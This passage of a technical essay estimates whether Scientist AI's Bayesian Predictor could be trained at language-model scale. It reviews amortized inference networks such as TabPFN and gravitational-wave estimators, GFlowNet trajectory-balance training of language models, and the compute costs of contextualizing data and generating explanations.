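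A better network can regain some of the lost accuracy. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) describes a single transformer that handles missing detectors and different frequency ranges. It analysed 48 real events with 17 combinations of settings and had a median efficiency of 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for an older design trained for fixed settings. Sampling took under five seconds, and correction took another five to ten minutes. The researchers estimate that all their experiments would previously have required 94 separate networks.

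Training took about nine and a half days on eight GPUs, or roughly 1,800 GPU-hours. The language-model example used 4.4 million chip-hours, about 2,400 times as many, before allowing for differences between chips. A budget of that size would therefore provide much more computation for harder problems. But these networks infer about 15 numbers from one kind of signal, and their results don't show how fast the required computation grows as the questions become more general.

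### TabPFN and prior-fitted networks

TabPFN, a network for predicting missing entries in tables, covers a much wider range of problems. For example, it can predict a new patient's diagnosis from a table of patients whose diagnoses are known. A conventional program would train a new model for each table, but TabPFN takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing entry in one forward pass, without changing its parameters.

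It belongs to a family called prior-data fitted networks, which also learn from simulated pairs. Here the hidden cause is the process that generated the table. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) describe the simulator in *Beyond Foundation Models*. It typically draws a random graph of which columns influence which, then random functions that determine how, and then a way of observing the results. It generates a table and hides some of the entries. The network learns to predict the hidden entries under log loss and never outputs the graph. By the same derivation as before, its best prediction is an average over all the processes that could have produced the table, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this works without anyone computing the average.

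This is close to what Scientist AI's Predictor is meant to do. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for prior-fitted networks, reports that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 5 seconds than any competitor did with 4 hours of tuning. If each table saves 4 hours, 2,500 tables would make up for a training run of 10,000 hours. TabPFN is also a commercial success. Prior Labs, the company that develops it, reports more than three million downloads in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

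That version, released in May 2026, was trained only on synthetic tables and handles up to a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September and ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. It scored 130 Elo points higher than a leading system that combines many tuned models, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, and it took a fifth of the time.

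The savings are smaller in some uses. TabPFN avoids training on each new table, but each prediction requires running a large network. Chistyakov and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 took 0.24 to 3.3 seconds to predict a single row. An ensemble based on decision trees took 4.4 milliseconds and ranked slightly higher on a broader benchmark. They had chosen the ensemble's settings using 4,000 synthetic tables, so simulated data can provide part of its benefit without an amortized network. The newer TabPFN-3.5 ranked above the ensemble. However, Prior Labs found that tuned conventional networks still did best on very large tables and on data where the test cases come from a later period or a new group.

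Good predictions on real tables also don't establish that TabPFN is close to the posterior, because nobody knows the true posterior for real data such as a hospital's records. Comparing it with a method that can compute its posterior exactly is more informative. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian curve-fitting method that needs steeply more computing time as the number of data points grows. On the hardest case it timed, the Gaussian process took about 830 seconds on a CPU and TabPFN took 4.8 seconds on a GPU. But the two methods start from different priors, so their answers would differ even if TabPFN matched its own posterior perfectly.

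The cleanest way to test whether a network approximates the posterior is to train it on a prior simple enough that the posterior is known. According to *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), the concrete evidence that prior-fitted networks match their posteriors comes mainly from the 2021 paper that introduced them, which tested Gaussian processes and small neural networks. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network, is therefore strong evidence that amortization can give useful predictions with little computation on a wide range of problems, but weaker evidence that those predictions are close to the posterior.

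Researchers have begun to reuse such networks for other kinds of inference. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a network trained on synthetic tables to summarize the output of scientific simulators, so that a second network can estimate the posterior from the summary. If this works well, a single training run for the first network could serve many fields, much as companies now build on a shared language model.

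### Does language-model training already do this?

The derivation for simulated pairs also applies to ordinary text. Suppose each document has a hidden cause, such as its author, its topic or the task it illustrates. A language model learns to predict the next token under log loss. Its best prediction averages the predictions under each possible cause, weighted by that cause's posterior probability given the text so far. On this view, pretraining is already amortized Bayesian inference, so the amortization takes no computation beyond ordinary training.

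Supporters of this view point to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. After reading three French words with their English translations, it will translate a fourth without being retrained, so it seems to have inferred the task from the examples. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a growing body of work that explains this ability as Bayesian inference.

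If the explanation is exactly right, a model's predictions should pass two tests. First, a forecast should not change on average as more evidence arrives. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.50 before anyone looks at the lawn. It will rise to 0.71 if the grass is wet and fall to 0.12 if it is dry, and these average to 0.50 when weighted by the probabilities of wet and dry grass. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Second, the order of the examples should not affect the predictions when the examples are independent draws from the same source.

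Language models fail both. *From Drift to Coherence* cites experiments from 2024 that found violations of the martingale property on several synthetic tasks. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that reordering the examples in a prompt can change the next-token probabilities, and concludes that present models can't be exactly Bayesian. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces this dependence on order by using reordered versions of the prompt, but each query then takes more computation.

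These failures don't show how far the models are from the posterior, because any approximation can fail an exact test. According to *PFN-TS* (2026), TabPFN doesn't satisfy the martingale property exactly either, although its developers trained it to make Bayesian predictions. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* argues that a model's total log loss over a text can stay close to that of an ideal Bayesian predictor even if order affects the model's predictions.

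A model can have a low average log loss and still make errors that matter for safety. Suppose the correct probability is 0.71 and a model outputs 0.74 or 0.68, depending on the order of the examples. Its average log loss is then less than half a percent above the minimum, which would be an excellent approximation for most purposes. But its error is three percentage points, and the guardrail with the 1% threshold was already useless at an error of one.

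The evidence from in-context learning is also limited because the hidden causes a language model averages over are causes of text. If people often repeat a false claim, a model can predict their sentences very well by inferring that the writer believes it, without inferring whether it is true. Pretraining therefore supports the idea that a network can amortize inference over very many hidden causes with a language model's compute, but these may not be the causes Scientist AI has to infer.

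### What general world knowledge lacks

The gravitational-wave networks and TabPFN both depend on a simulator that produces hidden causes together with data. Nobody has such a simulator for general world knowledge. To create training pairs for the question of whether a drug works, it would have to sample worlds where the drug works and worlds where it doesn't, then generate the trials, articles and arguments that would appear in each. A language model could write such articles, but the inference network would then learn the language model's assumptions about how evidence relates to truth.

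Errors in a simulator carry over into the answers. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that if the simulator is wrong, even the exact posterior may favor explanations that mean little in reality. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that priors can similarly bias a network's estimates of causal effects. Simulator errors matter even in a field with very good simulators. BilbyFlow was well calibrated on simulated noise, but slightly overconfident about extreme values when Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to real detector noise.

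Random graphs are a very crude model of hospitals and banks, yet TabPFN, a network trained on them, predicts real data from both. Proponents can reasonably argue that a rough simulator of the world might also be good enough. However, each table includes rows with known answers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, which can correct a poor prior. A disputed historical claim or a prediction about a new technology has few or no comparable cases with known answers.

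The successful networks also answer a fixed family of questions. DINGO always infers the same properties of a merger, and TabPFN always predicts one column from the others, so their developers can generate practice questions of exactly the kind users will ask. Scientist AI is supposed to evaluate any statement, including statements about explanations that no one has proposed yet. Its designers can choose a broad set of practice questions, but they can't know in advance how well accuracy on those will carry over to other questions.

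Some parts of world knowledge have simulators, including much of physics, computer programs and games such as Go, and the claim about computation per step is well supported there. Elsewhere, developers may be able to score a proposed explanation by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, but the network would have to learn from those scores without any correct samples to train on.

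## Training a sampler when no correct samples are available

Being able to score explanations is not enough to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability. Knowing that one explanation scores twice as high as another is not enough to determine how many others there are or how well they score.

Ordinary language models already have this problem. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short story that starts with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy, well-fed one. A language model can score any sentence proposed for the middle by computing the probability of the whole story. But it writes from left to right, so it generates the middle without taking the ending into account. Sampling the middle from the posterior would require summing over every possible sentence, and a 50,000-token vocabulary allows about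 10⁴⁷ ten-token sentences.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, learn to sample using only scores. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its score. The papers below, several of which Bengio coauthored, are probably the closest existing tests of how Scientist AI might learn where it has no simulator.

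### The trajectory-balance loss

Training repeats four steps:

1. The network starts with an empty object and assigns a probability to each possible first piece, such as a word. It draws one piece with those probabilities, adds it, and continues until the object is complete.
2. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces drawn gives q(X), the probability of building this particular object X.
3. A separate calculation gives the object's score, R(X).
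4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a loss that compares q(X) with R(X).

The sequence of choices that leads to an object is its trajectory, and a widely used loss is called trajectory balance. Falet, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Delta-AI*, write it as

L(X) = (log Z + log q(X) − log R(X))²

Z is a positive number that estimates the sum of all the scores, and the algorithm learns it along with the network. The loss is zero when Z × q(X) equals R(X). If the network has to answer many queries, q and Z also depend on the query.

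Suppose there are only three objects, A, BA and BB, with scores of 1, 2 and 5. The network first picks A or B. Picking A completes the object, while picking B means the network must add a second piece, either A or B. Before training, the network gives each option a probability of one half at both choices, and the estimate of Z starts at 4.

| Object | Score | q before training | Z × q | Loss | q at zero loss |
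|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| BA | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.250 |
| BB | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.59 | 0.625 |

For A, Z × q is higher than the score, so training makes A less likely. For BA and BB it is lower, so training makes them more likely. On balance, training also raises Z. The loss reaches zero on all three objects when Z is 8 and the network chooses B first with probability 7/8 and then B again with probability 5/7. BB then has probability 7/8 × 5/7 = 5/8, which is its share of the total score.

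The same result holds for any number of objects. If the loss is zero on every object, then Z × q(X) = R(X) for every X. Adding up both sides over all objects gives Z = Σ R(X), because the probabilities q(X) sum to 1. It follows that

q(X) = R(X) / Σ R(X)

If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the sum is P(y), the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule, and q is the posterior. P(y) doesn't have to be computed separately, because training produces it along with q.

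The formula is slightly longer for objects that the network can build in more than one order, such as a set of three statements, which has six possible orders. For these objects, the full loss includes a second set of probabilities, called the backward policy, which divides an object's score among its trajectories. According to *PowerFlow* (2026), the backward policy is needed only during training. Text doesn't need it because a language model always writes from left to right.

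### What zero loss requires

The proof assumes zero loss on every object, including those the network has never built. Suppose the network in the example stops producing BB early on. It can then reach probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for BA, with Z at 3. The loss is zero on both objects it still produces, even though BB should come up 62.5% of the time.

This could not easily happen with simulated pairs, because BB would make up five-eighths of the training examples. A GFlowNet usually learns from objects it has built itself, so developers have to make sure it finds the good ones. It also can't build every object when there are 300 yes/no unknowns, so it has to generalize from the objects it has scored to the rest.

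Trajectory balance helps with this because it allows training on objects from any source that gives every object some chance of appearing. Developers can therefore reuse old samples or add explanations that people have written. This is called off-policy training because the samples don't have to come from the network's current policy, meaning its current probabilities for each choice.

The guarantee establishes that the loss has the right target, which is the kind of condition *Safety from Honesty* sets for any objective. Like the convergence assumption in that paper, the guarantee does not specify how many steps training will take.

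### Matching scores or maximizing them

Reinforcement learning usually trains a network to get the highest average score. In the example, such a network would always produce BB and average 5 points, while a network that samples objects in proportion to their scores would average 3.75. Always choosing BB makes sense for someone who wants the best object, but it is wrong as inference because it gives a probability of 100% to an explanation that should get 62.5%.

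The contrast is less sharp in practice, because developers often penalize a language model for moving far from its pretrained version. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, explain that the best possible result of such training has the form

q(X) ∝ (pretrained probability of X) × e^(c × reward)

where c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. If c is 1, each extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable relative to its pretrained probability. This is Bayes' rule with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore already has a posterior as its target.

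Falet and colleagues note that when all samples come from the current network, trajectory balance also has the same expected gradient as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the target. Its main practical advantage is therefore that it can also use samples from other sources. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that this matters because a network that learns only from its own current samples can settle on a few answers and stop exploring.

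### The first results with language models

Hu and colleagues were the first to train language models this way. They fine-tuned pretrained models of up to 6 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Their loss was a variant of trajectory balance that applies the same condition to every stretch of a sequence and doesn't require a separate estimate of Z.

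In the paper's simplest test, a 6-billion-parameter model had to pick a random whole number between 0 and 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers and the uniform distribution was 3.37, about the same as for a model that chooses evenly among only three or four numbers. Reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every valid number doesn't fix this, because every distribution over those numbers earns the same expected reward. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001. This is very good evidence that the method can match a known target distribution, but there were only 101 possible answers.

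The other tasks had too many possible answers to compute the posterior, so Hu and colleagues measured performance instead. In one task, the model had to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The latent variable was the sequence of steps. The training data contained 1,000 problems with answers and another 50 with the steps written out. PPO, in the table, is a common reinforcement-learning method.

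| Numbers in the problem | 20 examples in the prompt | Supervised training | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.5% | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| 5 (none in training) | 10.5% | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

These large gains probably don't come from a close match to the posterior. Each sequence of steps was scored by its probability under the original language model, which often gave useless steps a high probability. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, repeating the problem had a log score of −2.39, while the correct steps had −11.72. A sampler that matched the posterior exactly would therefore repeat the problem about 11,000 times as often as it wrote the correct steps.

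Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution, which makes it less likely to settle on one faulty high-scoring answer. That may be part of the explanation, but a perfect match would have performed badly here. The 50 written-out solutions they used as starting samples seem to have mattered a lot, since accuracy on three-number problems fell to 22.6% without them. So the method still needed some correct samples, though far fewer than supervised training on simulated pairs.

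The results on language tasks were more modest. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence about a film stated facts or an opinion, with a short reason as the latent variable. With 20 labelled examples, the GFlowNet reached 81.1% accuracy and supervised training reached 69.1%. With 50, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%. In another task, the model filled in a missing sentence in a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the GFlowNet's stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised training and 4.3 for the original stories.

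The training runs were tiny by the standards of language models. The arithmetic run took 1,000 steps with 512 samples each, and no sample was longer than 20 tokens, so it generated at most about 10 million tokens, compared with 15 trillion for training in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) list several limitations in their conference slides, also titled *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*: training is slower than supervised fine-tuning, finding good samples is still hard, and each model learns only one task. The method also assumes that the original language model is a good model of the world, since its probabilities supply the scores.

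### Training time compared with MCMC

Falet and colleagues report that training a network took less time than a single MCMC run on problems with 64 and 256 yes/no unknowns, which would make amortization especially attractive.

They didn't use trajectory balance, which they say scales poorly as the number of unknowns grows. It has to fill in every unknown before it can compute a score, and that one score then has to guide all the choices that led to it. Their method, Δ-AI, changes one unknown at a time. If X′ is the same as X except for that unknown, the loss is

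(log [R(X) / R(X′)] − log [q(X) / q(X′)])²

In the lawn example, "both" scored 0.24 times as much as "rain only", so the network has to make it 0.24 times as probable. The normalizing constant cancels in this ratio, as it does in MCMC. If each unknown depends directly on only a few others, nearly everything else cancels too, and a training step needs only a small group of unknowns. If the network gets every such ratio right, it gets the whole distribution right, as long as no setting scores zero, because changes to one unknown at a time can connect any two settings.

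The comparison used distributions with sharp peaks, where MCMC has trouble moving between modes. Falet and colleagues ran 10,000 chains in parallel, using two methods that change the unknowns one or a few at a time. The Δ-AI network finished training before the chains had converged to the target distribution, so the break-even number here was a single query. Once trained, the network could produce more samples with almost no further computation.

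The result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the choice of MCMC method. Falet and colleagues used annealing to train Δ-AI, making the peaks less sharp at first and then gradually sharpening them. They also annealed the MCMC runs that supplied the reference samples, but don't mention doing so for the chains they compared with Δ-AI. Annealed MCMC would have been a stronger baseline, since it was accurate enough to supply the reference samples.

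In another test, on real data, 164 yes/no latent variables had to account for images of handwritten digits. Δ-AI again converged fastest. MCMC was third slowest of the eight methods, and the two slower ones were both amortized, including a type of GFlowNet. Amortization can therefore beat MCMC on training time alone, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Δ-AI also depends on knowing which unknowns directly affect which others, and on the groups of directly related unknowns being small. Falet and colleagues name large groups as an important limitation. Some scientific models have a suitable structure, but general world knowledge probably doesn't. A statement about whether a drug works may bear on thousands of other statements, and nobody has a complete list of the connections.

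### Scaling up to larger language models

Since 2025, several teams have used trajectory balance to train language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks. Bartoldson and colleagues worked mostly with models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They had some chips generate answers continuously while another chip trained on the stored results, which is possible because the loss can be computed on old samples. On school mathematics, their system trained 1.5 times as fast as the quickest competing method and was 1.8% more accurate.

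The largest speedups are in elapsed time rather than total computation. An earlier GFlowNet system took 37.4 hours on one GPU to train a model to find prompts that provoke harmful output. The new system took 5.7 hours on eight GPUs, about a fifth more GPU time in total. Old samples were also less useful than the theory might suggest. On a summarization task, a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries 82% of the time when half of the training queries used recent samples, but only 67% when 40% did.

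Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, moved to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The target was the pretrained model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, as in the formula above. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. A small extra network learned to estimate log Z for each question.

Long answers caused problems because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens. If tokens have a typical probability of 60%, an 8,000-token answer has a log probability of about −4,000, and squaring differences between numbers of that size can produce very large updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided each answer's log probability by its length.

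*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that FlowRL training was unstable. In a log of 421 FlowRL steps, 55 had gradients larger than a million, while those of standard reinforcement learning stayed below about 6. They attribute the instability to the network that estimates log Z, which starts from random values and has only a few hundred steps to learn. Replacing its output with random noise slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score, from 35.6% to 36.2%. The same change reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the estimate probably helped the larger model.

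Training can work even with a random Z. When the samples come from the current network, log Z cancels out of the average update, at least in the original form of the loss, because the probabilities have to sum to 1 and the network can't make every answer more probable at once. A bad estimate of Z then makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average.

GFlowRL, the method Liu and colleagues propose, estimates log Z without an extra network. It generates 16 answers to each question and averages log [R(X) / q(X)] over them. In the example with three objects, if the network gave each a probability of one third, this average would put Z at about 6.5 instead of the true 8. As the network gets closer to the target, the ratio approaches 8 for every object, so the estimate does too. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used the same kind of average. So had *GFlowPO* (2026), which trains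 a model to write prompts, after attempts to learn log Z directly proved unstable there too.

The table shows the average scores that Liu and colleagues report on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The last two models are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL | GPUs |
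|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% | 8 |
| 32 billion | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 32 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 74.5% | 75.8% | Did not converge | 78.3% | 32 |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 81.3% | 82.4% | Did not converge | 83.4% | 64 |

GFlowRL performed best at every model size. On the largest model, it led by about one percentage point after only 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. This is good evidence that distribution matching can work in large language models without reducing performance, even in mixture-of-experts models, where FlowRL did not converge.

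### Are these models close to their targets?

A method can evidently improve benchmark scores a good deal before it closely matches its target distribution. Liu and colleagues tested the match more directly on an artificial target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, about the usual length of this kind of language-model training, FlowRL's samples were still nearly uniform, while GFlowRL had begun to spread its samples over the peaks. Yet FlowRL beat GRPO by ten percentage points on mathematics with the 32-billion-parameter model.

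The target is also no longer quite the posterior. Liu and colleagues prove that GFlowRL has the right solution without the division by length, though they note that training isn't guaranteed to reach it. With the division, their formula for the zero-loss solution gives longer correct answers too much weight. Suppose a tenth of the pretrained model's answers to a question are correct, and nearly all its answers are about the same length. A correct answer twice as long would then get about ten times the weight it should. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because answers to the same question usually vary only modestly in length. In this example, a correct answer 10% longer than the rest would get about 26% too much weight.

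Such a distortion would matter for a system that is supposed to report probabilities, though it hardly matters for solving mathematics problems, where any correct answer will do. If longer explanations got extra weight, that would work against the prior in Scientist AI, which favours short theories.

Mathematics also has unusually reliable scores, because a program can compare each final answer with the known solution. The natural score in *GFlowPO* was less reliable. It was a posterior over prompts, the prior probability of a prompt multiplied by the likelihood of the training answers given that prompt. This likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy on new questions, so the researchers replaced the likelihood with the number of training questions answered correctly. That was sensible for finding good prompts, but the result is no longer a Bayesian posterior. Scientist AI couldn't make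 the same substitution for most latent statements, because nobody has an answer key for them.

### The distance from a frontier run

The 235-billion-parameter model is the largest in this line of work, and its training used very little computation. It was trained for 30 steps, each with 128 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 61,000 answers in total. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, that is at most about 2 billion tokens. If we allow 10 FLOPs per active parameter per token for generating, scoring and learning from the answers, the total is roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

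Grok 4's training run took roughly a million times as many, and even the 70-billion-parameter example took about 14,000 times as many. Liu and colleagues also started with a model whose ordinary pretraining had already supplied both its knowledge and the prior in its target. Their experiment is therefore closest to LawZero's plan to continue training an existing language model. It provides much less evidence about the other plan, which is to train a network from scratch to approximate the posterior.

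## How large the training run would have to be

The training bill has two parts, preparing the data and running the training steps:

total compute = data preparation + cost per step × number of steps

Scientist AI's design leaves the data pipeline and the training objective open, so the figures below are illustrations. The baseline is the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This example is realistic, since *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model with the same size and number of training tokens, and estimates its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which implies that the chips ran at roughly 32% of their peak speed. The earlier estimate assumed 40%, which gave 4.4 million hours. At $2 an hour, the real run would have cost about $12 million rather than the estimated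 $9 million.

### Turning text into claims and facts

Scientist AI's data must separate claims from facts, so a program first has to rewrite the raw text, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of text that makes no claim about the world but can still be included, since it is a fact that somebody said them.

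Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with a note of who said it, where and when. Facts will therefore be a small part of the data, but the system needs them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the network learns from them how users will later phrase questions about whether something is true. He expects to get many of these facts from computer-checked proofs and program outputs.

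The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Wiblin suggested having existing language models label who said what, and Bengio said that was the plan. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters does the work, at 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the output is as long as the input, rewriting 15 trillion tokens takes

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs

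or about 8% of the baseline run.

AI developers already rewrite web text on a large scale to improve their training data, so we can compare this with actual rewriting runs. *RePro* (2025) reports how long four methods took to rephrase 72 billion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens that a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced. The table scales these figures up to 15 trillion tokens.

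| Method | Reported H100 GPU-hours | Scaled to 15 trillion tokens | Share of the 4.4-million-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro, 1 billion parameters | 698 | 145,000 | 3% |
| RePro, 4 billion parameters | 1,536 | 320,000 | 7% |
| WRAP | 2,095 | 436,000 | 10% |
| FinePhrase | About 14,700 | 454,000 | 10% |
| ReWire | 63,360 | 13.2 million | 300% |

The 8% estimate is in line with the compute most methods use. ReWire needs more because it uses a 70-billion-parameter model. How much compute contextualization takes therefore depends mostly on how capable the rewriting model has to be.

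For ordinary rephrasing, a small model is enough. Niklaus and colleagues found no benefit from models above 1 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that 8-billion-parameter models did only marginally better than 3-billion-parameter ones. But these studies measured how useful the rewritten text was for training a language model. Contextualization also requires correct attribution, because a claim wrongly marked as a fact enters the data as certain. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference, and the 2026 paper recommends data-quality checks to catch them.

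How much the rewriting model has to judge also matters. LawZero's essay lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, while the 2026 paper counts communicated scientific theories as claims. Recording who said something is fairly easy, but deciding which science is settled takes much more knowledge and might need a model closer to ReWire's size.

Some published projects used a larger share of their compute on data, mainly because the models they trained were small. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic training corpus. Across the whole project, including development, generating text took 10,804 GPU-hours and training took 4,936. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), data generation took 26.7% of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.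 Training a larger model takes more compute per token, while the compute needed to rewrite each token can stay the same.

The relative overhead would be high for LawZero's own prototypes. Rewriting 15 trillion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model would add more than 50% to the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model on them, but about 0.1% to the compute for a run the size of Grok 4's. Developers can also reuse the rewritten data for every later model.

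The labels also make the text longer, so training takes more compute. If each 50-token statement gains 10 tokens about its source, the network has 20% more text to train on. That adds about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to the baseline run, more than twice what the rewriting takes. Short labels, or one label for a whole document, would avoid most of this.

Even so, data preparation is unlikely to determine whether training Scientist AI takes about as much compute as training a language model. If a small model does the rewriting, data preparation adds perhaps 10% to 30% to the baseline, including the extra compute needed to train on the longer text.

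### Training from scratch

Remark 3.27 of the 2026 paper specifies that the Predictor in the full version of Scientist AI does not start from a pretrained language model, so its developer can't save money by reusing a model it already has, as companies usually do. A pretrained model has already learned from text that doesn't separate claims from facts, and the guarantees depend on the Predictor having learned that distinction from enough contextualized data.

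In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. Only their long-term plan involves training a new network from scratch.

The two plans need very different amounts of compute. Suppose each training step takes five times as much compute as a language model's. Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens then takes five times the compute of the baseline run. Fine-tuning on 1% as many tokens takes 5% of the baseline's compute, which would cost less than half a million dollars at the earlier prices. A cheap and successful fine-tuned guardrail would therefore be little evidence of what the version with the guarantees would cost. It is more reasonable to use fine-tuned models as evidence about safety and reasoning accuracy, which is the use Remark 3.27 suggests.

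Training from scratch also wastes most of the time spent evaluating early explanations, because an untrained Explainer proposes random strings of tokens. Developers could first train the network only to predict the recorded statements, then introduce explanations once it can write sensible ones. If the last fifth of the training tokens involved explanations and used five times as much compute per token, the whole run would use 1.8 times the baseline compute.

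### The cost of one step

Scientist AI has to generate explanations for each passage as well as learn to predict it. For the article about the drug, the Explainer might generate the explanations that the drug works, that the trial was too small, or that the manufacturer paid for the study. The network then learns how probable each explanation is and how well it predicts the article.

Suppose the network samples K explanations of L tokens each for a passage of T tokens. For each explanation, the costs per parameter are:

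- 2L FLOPs to write the explanation
- 6L FLOPs to train on the explanation
- 6T FLOPs to train on the passage, given the explanation

The total is K(8L + 6T), compared with 6T for a language model. Dividing one by the other gives

cost multiple = K × (1 + 4L / 3T)

This assumes that the Explainer and Predictor are the same network or two networks of the same size. It leaves out the compute for reading the passage before explaining it, which adds relatively little if all the explanations share one reading.

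| Explanations (K) | Tokens in each (L) | Tokens in passage (T) | Cost multiple | Price of the $9 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.03 | $9 million |
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 1.5 | $14 million |
| 4 | 200 | 1,000 | 5.1 | $46 million |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 18.7 | $168 million |

The claim about compute per step is almost exactly right in the first row, but one short explanation may not be enough. When a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements (Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper). A 1,000-token article might contain 20 claims of 20 tokens each. Restating them all takes 400 tokens, as in the second row, before the Explainer proposes any reasons why the author made them.

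With only one sampled explanation per passage, there are no alternatives to compare it with, and chance has a large effect on each update. But using 16 samples per question, as GFlowRL did in its short training runs, would take a great deal of compute over a whole pretraining run.

If training Scientist AI cost five times as much as training an equally large agent, a company that used it to monitor that agent would pay for the equivalent of about six ordinary training runs. Wiblin suggested the cost would roughly double, to two runs. Six might still be affordable.

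### Ways to make a step cheaper

The Explainer can reuse explanations, because one latent statement, such as whether a drug works, bears on every article about the drug. This would save little compute, since writing explanations takes only 5% of the total in the third row of the table and 14% in the fourth. Most of the rest goes to training the network on the same passage once for each explanation. The network can't share this work between explanations, because how it processes the passage depends on the explanation that came before it.

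A better way to save compute is to run the backward pass on only one explanation. The network could write four, use forward passes to score how well each predicts the article, and pick one to learn from, with higher-scoring explanations more likely to be picked. The compute per parameter is then K(4L + 2T) for writing and scoring, plus 4(L + T) for the backward pass. With four explanations of 200 tokens each, the multiple falls from 5.1 to 2.7. But the updates would be noisier, so the network might need more of them.

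Developers could shrink the training run further by explaining only some passages. If they explain a tenth of them and train on the rest in the ordinary way, the multiple of 5.1 falls to 1.4 and the multiple of 18.7 falls to 2.8. With 15 trillion tokens of data, the network would still practice explaining on 1.5 trillion. Predicting the other statements is useful too, since the posterior also has to predict what people say. On a strict reading, though, Requirement 4.6 might require the network to explain every claim.

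*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides a rough analogy. Its training data include short written reflections, which make up about 0.55% of the tokens. They fit inside the ordinary context window of 2,048 tokens, so they don't increase the compute per training step. For the smaller model, a later stage of training on annotated documents took about 220 GPU-hours, compared with 790 for a full pretraining run. Much of that stage's compute went to processing padding because the documents weren't packed tightly together, and the researchers expect better packing to remove most of this waste. Unlike these reflections, which were part of the dataset, an Explainer's explanations would have to be rewritten as the network learned.

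### Why writing explanations takes time

Counting FLOPs also understates how long a step takes. A network can train on all the tokens of an existing passage at once, but it has to write an explanation one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before.

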